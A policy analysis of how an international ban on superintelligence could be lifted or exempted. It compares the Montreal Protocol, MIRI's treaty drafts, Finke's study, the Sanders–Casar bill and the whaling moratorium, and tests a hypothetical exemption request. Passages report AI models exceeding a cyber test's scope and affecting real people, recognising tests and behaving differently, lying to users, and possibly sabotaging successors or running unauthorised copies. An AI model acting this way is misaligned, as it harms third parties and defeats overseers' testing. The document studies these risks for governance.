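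Unlike the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report gives its chair ultimate responsibility for the text, as the interim edition, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), states. This avoids week-long arguments over single lines, but it also makes it easier for a government to dismiss an unwelcome finding as one scientist's opinion.

That scientist, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel and signed the FLI statement. Under TEAP's rules, strong opinions are not conflicts of interest, so his support for a ban would not count as one. Still, the two reports are not fully independent checks on each other. The UN panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for one of its main conclusions, that governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late.

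Governments edit the IPCC's summaries but don't have to act on them. They cannot edit TEAP's advice, and any government that wants an exemption needs a decision from the parties. Governments neither approve the text of the two AI reports nor have to respond to it, so the experts have a great deal of freedom, but governments can ignore them without consequence.

The lack of a decision procedure matters less while superintelligence clearly cannot yet be built safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a statement in which the British government's AI Security Institute acknowledges that tests of AI models cannot yet certify that a system is safe. If a ban were in force, a report with that finding would leave it in place without a vote. The lack of a procedure would become a serious problem once respected scientists disagreed about whether a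 system could be built safely.

Speed would matter too. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, it would grow at least a thousandfold during a six-year IPCC cycle, and about three- to fivefold between January and November, the time a nomination takes under the ozone rules. A ban would presumably slow this growth, but a panel would still need to be able to reopen its advice between yearly meetings, as TEAP's medical committee did for Russia in 2013.

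### The US position

The United States has moved to leave the IPCC and has objected to the UN panel on AI, but it has not announced a withdrawal from the Montreal Protocol. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to leave 66 international bodies and treaties, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. The White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) does not list the Protocol, although it states that the review of other organisations is continuing. In May 2026 an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency was still co-chairing TEAP.

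The US withdrawal has put the IPCC's budget under significant pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). It also weakens the argument that keeping an expert panel out of decisions secures wide participation. The United States is leaving a body whose findings are not binding while remaining in the Montreal Protocol, which limits what its companies can produce. The IPCC's advisory role did not prevent this, although the most likely reason for leaving is the administration's opposition to climate policy, not a preference for one kind of expert panel.

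It also did not protect the UN panel on AI from American objections. The General Assembly had founded the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States requested a vote on the list of members. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and objected to UN attempts to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also quotes the delegate as saying that AI governance is "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Two American scientists nevertheless serve on the panel in a personal capacity.

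If the United States objects to a panel that can only publish reports, it would probably object more strongly to one whose advice led to a binding vote. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Without American consent, a treaty body could assess superintelligence but would have no legal authority over most of the machines a company might use to try to build it.

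## Who would lift a ban on superintelligence under current proposals

The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would decide whether its two conditions are met. Drafters of treaties and bills have to settle this, even if they choose to give nobody that power. The most detailed drafts are two texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two texts have the same technical limits but very different decision-makers.

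### MIRI's two drafts

The older text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published as an illustration on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters call its numbers guesses. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the Parties would elect the other ten.

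*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) keeps much of the wording but puts an Executive Council in charge, initially made up of the United States and China. The council oversees a Coalition Technical Body, and either government can veto that body's decisions.

Both drafts limit the computation used to train an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing.

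| Training run | Book treaty | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Agency must receive a report first; 30 days without a reply counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
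| Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies had already exceeded the upper limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they use computation as a substitute measure. It becomes less reliable over time because algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a system as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. The drafts therefore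 also restrict research into better algorithms. The ozone treaty's limits do not have this problem, because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage however efficiently it was made.

The drafts also let the head of the technical staff change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. By contrast, an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes at least a year to enter into force after it is proposed.

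Under the book treaty, if the council can't reach consensus on such a change within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those voting. A quorum is ten members, so six votes could be enough. The November report requires both the United States and China to agree.

The emergency power seems intended for tightening the limits, but both drafts also let the technical staff propose ordinary changes, which could include higher thresholds. Oddly, under the book treaty, a majority of the council could raise the limit for everyone, but an exception for one kind of activity needs a two-thirds vote. These exceptions could cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's head considers safe, and could allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The November report makes exceptions easier to get by letting the technical body grant them unless the United States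 or China objects.

None of these powers extends to superintelligence, which Article I of both drafts prohibits "by any means". Both define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a superintelligence that its developers had proved obedient would still be illegal. Governments would have to change the agreement to permit it, however good the evidence of safety.

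Under the book treaty, every Party must accept an amendment, but one that the council recommends passes unless a Party rejects it within 90 days. Either way, a single government could keep the ban in place, even if every scientist on the agency's staff wanted to end it.

### The missing exit

The If Anyone Builds It treaty has unlimited duration and states no condition for resuming development. Its Parties would hold a review conference every three years, but only to check that the treaty is achieving its purposes.

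Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest that the conditions for lifting restrictions may include:

- a strong research field in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
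- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The list does not name anyone to certify that a condition has been met. Since the Executive Council decides by consensus, the American and Chinese governments would presumably make that judgement.

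The first condition is also hard to reconcile with the ban. Scher and colleagues expect the toughest alignment problems to appear only in highly capable systems, which their agreement would prevent anyone from training. Researchers could build a long record of success on weaker systems without learning whether their methods would work on a superintelligence. Engineers could test a furnace by running a small pilot plant and measuring what escaped, but a weak AI system may differ from a dangerous one in more than scale.

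Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that work on such agreements has focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end. According to Finke, some people see the lack of consensus on an exit as a barrier to reaching any agreement. A government that expects large benefits from AI will hesitate to join if it cannot tell what would let it resume development.

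Scher and colleagues answer a related objection, that the halt would last too long. They reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can shorten it if the problem proves easier. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. They also do not want to rely on AI systems to do the alignment research quickly, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or might themselves be misaligned.

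This is a good argument against fixing an end date, but it doesn't explain how two rival governments would agree that the problem was solved. Scher and colleagues also admit that the agreement might not last long enough. Leaders who feared a secret project elsewhere might abandon it and try to build superintelligence first. A way to lift the ban that both governments trusted could make that less tempting.

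### Finke's comparison of relaxation conditions

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, presented the study at a July 2026 workshop. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training computation, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap. Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy: the condition reflects whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it.
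- Verifiability: everyone can tell when the condition holds.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about the risks has a plausible way out.
- Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ratings are the author's qualitative judgements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
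|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Leaving the conditions for later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

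(The discussion in the study rates precedent for having no condition as low, although the table has medium.)

Expert consensus falls under "progress in preparedness", the only type with high accuracy. Finke considers a council of AI safety experts that would have to approve any relaxation of the cap by governments. Governments could ask it for an overall forecast, such as the chance of human extinction over 25 years with and without the agreement. The study's wording reverses this test, so that the agreement would end if it were substantially reducing the risk. Even with the wording corrected, a government might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be willing to accept more risk. Finke expects governments to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty.

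They could ask narrower questions instead, such as whether researchers have solved a list of technical problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, or whether a capable AI system produces no harmful output when paid testers attack it. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A panel that had certified the system after the private test would have been wrong.

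The absence of accidents is a poor substitute, because harmless behaviour by restricted systems is weak evidence of how unrestricted ones would behave. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends putting the restrictions in place for five years and using that time to set up an organisation that would propose the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If governments could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A government could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone had taken to build a frontier data centre. The book treaty requires twelve months' notice, and a departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters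 of AI chips.

The five-year term avoids an endless ban, but the agreement Finke describes ends unless governments agree to continue it. A government that wanted to resume development could refuse to extend it, and companies that expected it to lapse could use its last year to prepare for larger training runs. Under the ozone rules, a ban stays in place when governments disagree. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories decide on an extension when unanimity seems unlikely. This would make an extension easier, but the restrictions would still end by default.

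Finke's survey of nine earlier treaties covers the Montreal Protocol but discusses only its withdrawal clause, which no country has used. It leaves out exemptions and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's role in judging them. The panel's record on exemptions might justify raising the precedent rating for progress in preparedness from low to medium, but no higher, because the panel advised on limited uses of a chemical and never on whether to end a ban.

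### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, which avoids the need to specify how the ban would end. Only Congress could lift it, by passing another law.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the bill covers AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matched human performance would have been illegal under the summary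 but might be legal under the bill.

The bill treats other advanced AI differently. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MIRI's upper limit. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Anyone can check whether these conditions are met, but they measure whether the government is ready to regulate, not whether the technology has become safer.

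After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of experts would give the department scientific and technical advice. This is the closest of these proposals to an ozone nomination, because a named applicant submits a plan and an authority with expert advisers approves or refuses it. But a company could not use the procedure to seek approval for superintelligence.

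Much would still depend on how the department decided which systems counted as superintelligence. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models lied to their users. The ban on precursors could therefore cover products already on sale if read strictly, and officials would be under pressure to read it loosely.

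Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. The bill would also direct the US government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If MIRI's American–Chinese council existed today, Trump would hold one of its two vetoes.

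### The whaling moratorium

None of these proposals has been tried. The closest historical case of a ban that could be lifted on scientific grounds is the moratorium on commercial whaling, which Finke's survey does not cover.

The International Whaling Commission consists of governments that have joined a 1946 treaty. It can change the treaty's catch limits by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast. In July 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Supporters argued that scientists knew too little about whale populations to set safe limits.

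The governments added a review clause in paragraph 10(e) of the treaty's Schedule. Under it, they would keep the ban under review "based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits. The clause did not require them to change the ban.

The Commission's Scientific Committee spent years developing a safer way to calculate catch limits, called the Revised Management Procedure. Earlier methods needed biological data that nobody could measure reliably. The new procedure used only past catches and estimates of whale numbers, and it set lower limits when the estimates were uncertain. It set the limit at zero for any stock below 54% of its original size.

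Several teams designed competing procedures, and the committee tested them on simulated whale populations over a hundred years of hunting. The tests included false catch records, biased surveys and a deteriorating environment. The committee could therefore show how each procedure would perform when its information was wrong, without putting whales at risk.

In 1993 the committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure, but the Commission declined to adopt it. The committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the procedure a year later but refused to use it until governments agreed on a system of inspectors and observers. Talks on that system were deadlocked by 2006, and the zero limits stayed in force.

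There was a reasonable argument for requiring inspection. Even a cautious catch limit is of little use if whalers ignore it, and Russian scientists revealed in the early 1990s that Soviet fleets had concealed well over 100,000 catches. But several governments had also come to oppose any commercial whaling on principle, so the committee's calculation of how many whales people could safely kill did not address their objection. Lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority, and these governments could block it without persuading anyone else.

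Governments that wanted to hunt whales found other ways to do so. Norway had formally objected to the moratorium in 1982, so under the treaty it was not bound. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and later set its own limits with a less cautious version of the committee's procedure. Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling in 2018, lost the vote by 41 to 27, and left the Commission the following year.

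The whaling moratorium's survival is partly reassuring for supporters of a superintelligence ban. It outlasted a favourable scientific report, and governments could insist on enforcement before relaxing it. The FLI statement would likewise require public support as well as scientific consensus. But a government deciding whether to join such a ban could conclude that those who oppose lifting it will find new reasons to keep it once the scientists are satisfied. The moratorium continued for its other members after Japan left. If a country with enough computing power left a superintelligence ban to build a superintelligence, the other members' restraint might no longer protect them.

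### Lifting a ban and exempting one project

Whaling also shows how exemptions can operate while a general ban continues. The Commission sets separate catch limits for indigenous communities, such as those in Alaska that hunt bowhead whales, with advice from its Scientific Committee. A government can also issue its own permits to kill whales for research. The Commission has no power to refuse these permits, so the applicant's own government decides whether the exemption applies. Japan used such permits to kill hundreds of whales in most years, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research.

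Lifting a ban on superintelligence would change the law for everyone, including developers whose plans nobody has examined, so governments would need reason to believe that developers in general could build it safely. An exemption would leave the ban in place and allow one applicant to carry out a specific project. Before granting it, governments would need to know whether that project's design, staff, security and supervision were good enough.

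| Proposal or ban | Who can lift or loosen it for everyone | Who can exempt one activity | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Council majority for the thresholds; all Parties for the ban itself | Two-thirds of the council, but not for superintelligence | Ban continues |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | Technical body, unless either government vetoes; not for superintelligence | Ban continues |
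| Finke | The signatories, or a chosen group of them | No procedure recommended | Restrictions end after five years |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress | New department, but not for superintelligence | Ban continues |
| Whaling moratorium | Three-quarters of votes cast | The Commission for indigenous hunting; each government for its own research | Ban continues |

The distinction between relaxing the agreement and granting an exemption is less clear for one of MIRI's suggested conditions. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project as a condition for lifting restrictions. Finke classifies this as a way of relaxing the agreement, but assumes that everyone outside the project would remain bound by the original limits, which would make it an exemption for one project.

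If governments ever decide to go ahead with superintelligence, an exemption would let them attach conditions and keep the ban in place for less careful developers. A joint project would also ease the fear that one country was gaining control of the technology. But Finke thinks such a project might need more cooperation than governments have ever achieved, and any country whose participation was required could block it.

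The Montreal Protocol's essential-use exemptions allow set quantities of ozone-depleting substances, but governments could not ration superintelligence this way. A single superintelligence could endanger everyone, so approving one project might carry much of the risk of lifting the ban entirely. The main safety benefit of approving only one would come from choosing the most careful project and keeping the others stopped.

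Neither MIRI draft nor the Sanders–Casar bill provides a way to apply for such an exemption. A developer that believed it could build superintelligence safely would have to persuade governments to change the treaty or the law before any official had the authority to approve its design.

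## A request to build superintelligence tested against the ozone rules

No government has ever asked a treaty body for permission to build a superintelligence, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a treaty bans superintelligence and copies the Montreal Protocol's essential-use rules almost word for word. In January 2030 one Party, Norland, nominates a project. Its leading AI company wants to train one superintelligent system and run it for three years in one data centre, to find treatments for dementia. In the nomination, Norland describes tight security, promises to admit outside testers and states how much computation the project will use. A panel modelled on TEAP will advise by the end of April, and the Parties will decide in November.

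### Defining the activity

Russia applied to use CFC-113, a known substance that a laboratory could identify from a sample. Norland needs permission for a system its company has not yet built, and before training the company can only guess whether the system will substantially outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A less scrupulous company would predict that its system would fall just short, and so would not apply.

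Testing the finished system would not settle the matter either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, gives them programming jobs and measures each job's length by the time a skilled person would need. A model's score is the length of the longest job it finishes in at least half of its attempts. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, scored about 17 hours in May 2026. METR warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not reliably measure even this model, which by Bello's account was not yet superintelligent.

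Testers can also disagree about the same model. Researchers at Fudan University concluded in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by being able to copy themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it.

American law now makes the word "superintelligence" harder to use. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Bello points out, the order defines the new term as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'". Under that definition, an ordinary spam filter would probably count as super intelligence, and a ban on "super intelligence" would cover most modern software.

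The definition may change. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a proper one for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In early December some agencies were still saying "AI", although Trump had called people who avoided the new term "the enemy" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

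Bello objects to the order because a word that covers every AI system can no longer mark the point at which governments should check more closely. Treaty drafters can avoid this problem by writing their own definition, much as the Protocol's annexes list chemicals by name. They would still have to persuade American officials to apply a definition that differs from the US government's.

ODP values let governments compare the harm from different chemicals, but even a good definition would not give them a unit for comparing the danger of AI projects. Computation is the nearest substitute. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. But two systems trained with the same amount of computation can differ in what they can do and in how reliably they follow instructions.

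Some companies have written thresholds based on what a model can do, and they can rewrite them. Anthropic promised stronger precautions for any model that could significantly help certain groups create chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 it acknowledged that a new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but said the model did not pose the risk the threshold was meant to capture. It changed the wording in May. The company may have been right about the risk, since early definitions are often clumsy. Under the ozone rules, however, only the Parties can revise the criteria an applicant must meet.

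### Need, alternatives and minimisation

Norland would probably pass the first test in Decision IV/25, which requires a use to be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. The use is finding treatments for dementia, and superintelligence is only the means, as CFCs were for delivering asthma drugs.

The alternatives test is much harder for Norland. A narrower AI system could model proteins and predict how drugs act on the brain without being able to run a company, persuade officials or design its own successor. If such a system could deliver the same treatments, the request would fail for the same reason the 1993 halon requests did, when the experts found that sprinklers and recycled halon were adequate substitutes. The panel would not have to decide whether superintelligence was dangerous. The narrower system might not need special permission, since MIRI's book treaty, for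 example, lets its agency make exceptions for medical technology.

Existing AI systems already weaken some possible arguments that superintelligence is needed. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it used only internally. A government that wanted superintelligence to prove theorems would have to explain what such models could not do. As permitted AI improved, fewer benefits would require superintelligence.

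Norland could reply that narrower AI would take fifteen years and superintelligence only three. The ozone rules give this argument some weight, because the Parties kept exempting CFCs for inhalers while companies developed substitutes. But the Parties were comparing two kinds of inhaler that doctors could examine, whereas nobody has tried the faster method Norland proposes. Doctors would also need years to test any new drug on patients, however quickly an AI system found it, so the difference in speed might be smaller than Norland expects.

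Refusal would also do less harm than it would have in the inhaler cases. Patients already relied on CFC inhalers, and a sudden refusal could have left some without medicine. If the Parties refused Norland, people with dementia would keep their existing treatments. Refusal might still lead to many deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented, but the panel could weigh that loss only if it had some evidence that the project would produce a cure.

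In one kind of request, narrower AI would not be an adequate substitute. Norland could claim that a rival was secretly building a superintelligence and that Norland needed its own for defence, because a weaker system might be no match for the rival's. The obvious alternative would be to inspect the rival's data centres and stop the project, but a technical panel could not judge whether that would work. Every other government could make the same claim, and approving Norland's project would strengthen their case. The Parties never had this problem with inhalers, because Russia's exemption did not give China a new need for CFCs.

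For an AI project, the minimisation test could mean running fewer copies of the system, keeping it off the internet and permitting only a short list of tasks. These precautions are sensible but limited, because even the smallest possible superintelligence would still be a superintelligence, whereas a company can make an inhaler with less CFC.

The last test is whether existing stocks could meet the need. It could block a second project but not the first. Software is easy to copy and can serve many users, so once the Parties had approved one superintelligence, they could tell later applicants to use it, as they told halon users to rely on recycled gas. Taken literally, the ozone rules would favour a single shared project. Norland's rivals would be unlikely to accept this if Norland controlled the system.

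If Norland passed all four tests, the Parties would know that people needed dementia treatments, that nothing else could provide them, and that the project was as small as possible. They would have learned nothing about whether the project was safe, because a greater need for the treatments doesn't make it any safer. The Parties could leave safety out of the exemption criteria for CFCs because they already knew roughly how much damage each tonne would do. They have no such estimate for superintelligence, so they would need a separate safety test.

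### What a measured safety standard would require

The approval of destruction technologies is the closest ozone precedent for such a test, and a comparable standard for AI would need the same elements.

| Element | Furnace | Superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to measure | Share of the chemical destroyed | None agreed; one candidate is the rate of unauthorised actions |
| Threshold | 99.99% | None agreed |
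| Test conditions | Close to normal operation | The system may recognise a test and behave differently |
| Cost of a failed trial | About a kilogram of escaped gas an hour in a small pilot plant | Possibly irreversible |

Researchers can already measure some failure rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this failure rate is about 11% to 35%. The testers had connected the model to the internet, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off, so the rate for ordinary users could be very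 different.

Suppose that the Parties borrowed the furnace standard and required fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs. Testers would need about 30,000 runs without a single failure to be 95% confident that a system met it:

number of runs = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

Testers could probably manage that many short runs. But a system that just met the standard would still fail about 100 times in a million tasks, and one failure by a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. Testing for a stricter limit, such as one failure in a million, would take about three million runs.

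The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. A furnace emits hydrogen fluoride whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI system that recognises a test could behave well for all 30,000 runs and differently afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. If they do, good results from a smaller model would be weak evidence about a larger one.

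Mathematical proof might avoid some of these problems. Finke describes a 2023 research agenda in which scientists would extract the algorithms a trained AI system uses, then prove that they meet stated safety requirements. Such a proof could in principle rule out certain harmful outputs or put an upper limit on their probability. Other governments could check it themselves, just as another laboratory can repeat an exhaust measurement. But someone would first have to define harm precisely, and the proof would not cover anything the definition left out.

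The evidence companies publish today falls far short of either kind of standard. Anthropic's report divides its safety argument into claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment it has not discovered. For one supporting claim, based on experiments with deliberately bad training, it goes only as far as "somewhat unlikely". These may be honest judgements, but the Parties could not compare them with a threshold.

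According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had also raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" since the previous report. Its best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research had become too easy to measure how much the models were improving.

METR reviewed the misalignment part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They called their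 review relatively lightweight, because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

This is the most important evidence in Norland's case, and it is unfavourable. The main reason to think the 2026 models were safe was that they could not do enough damage. A superintelligence would by definition lack that limit, so Norland would have to rely on safeguards and alignment training, the parts of the argument that persuaded METR least.

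METR's other reviews were mixed too. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the company's February report, found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

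The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks attempts to verify safety claims are premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether stronger systems would try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to pass them. Cotra considers the companies' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants investigators to produce more evidence before governments or companies set standards.

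If this is right, Norland's panel could neither honestly recommend the project on safety grounds nor prove that it would end in disaster. It would probably have to report that it was "unable to assess" the request, as TEAP's task force did with steam plasma arc technology in 2018. The task force needed only better data to assess that technology, but Norland's panel would first need a method for interpreting the data.

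### What the panel would be allowed to see

Norland's panel would depend on the applicant even more than the methyl bromide committee depended on growers, because Norland's company would hold the model, the training records and the logs of the model's actions. Bello warns that companies use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to have seen the first system that crosses the threshold for superintelligence.

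Examining the finished system would also come too late, as Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A misaligned model might sabotage its successor or start running unauthorised copies of itself while its developer is still using it internally. The risk also depends on the people and procedures around a model, for example on whether monitoring covers all its uses. The panel assessing Norland's project would need staff inside the company from the start of training, whereas TEAP mostly reads files and has only sometimes visited a factory.

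AI companies began to allow something like this in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gave six METR employees access similar to that of the company's own staff. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of information but cannot block publication. The company compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks.

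OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

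OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint, but his *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced the company to let them in.

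These evaluators can see more than TEAP's members usually can, but they have less authority. An inhaler company cannot dismiss TEAP's members, whereas Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

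A treaty could solve the authority problem by giving inspectors a right of entry. It would do less about social ties, because few people outside the industry and its close circle can evaluate leading models. TEAP has the same difficulty and settles for disclosure and recusal. Gyges would apply the stricter standard used for accountants, who cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. If applied strictly, that standard might leave Norland's panel with too few qualified members.

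The Parties would also have to vote on evidence that most of them could not see. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

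Cotra argues that outside scientists should not have to take such judgements on trust, and that publishing the evidence would also make it easier to tell good evaluators from friendly ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. But some of the evidence that would convince other governments that Norland's system was safe might also show them how to build one. TEAP's confidential files also contained trade secrets, but the worst result of a leak would have been to help a rival company make inhalers.

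### Decision, conditions and renewal

Norland would now need the other Parties' votes. Russia's permission to make inhalers gave it no power over its neighbours, so they had little reason to oppose the exemption. A working superintelligence, however, could give Norland a lasting military and economic advantage. Rivals might therefore vote against a safe project, and allies might support a dangerous one in the hope of sharing its benefits. Finke assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-year permit for either country alone would last about five times as long as that lead.

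Governments could reduce this rivalry by making the project international or promising to share its results. But the others would have to trust whichever government had physical control of the system to keep the promise.

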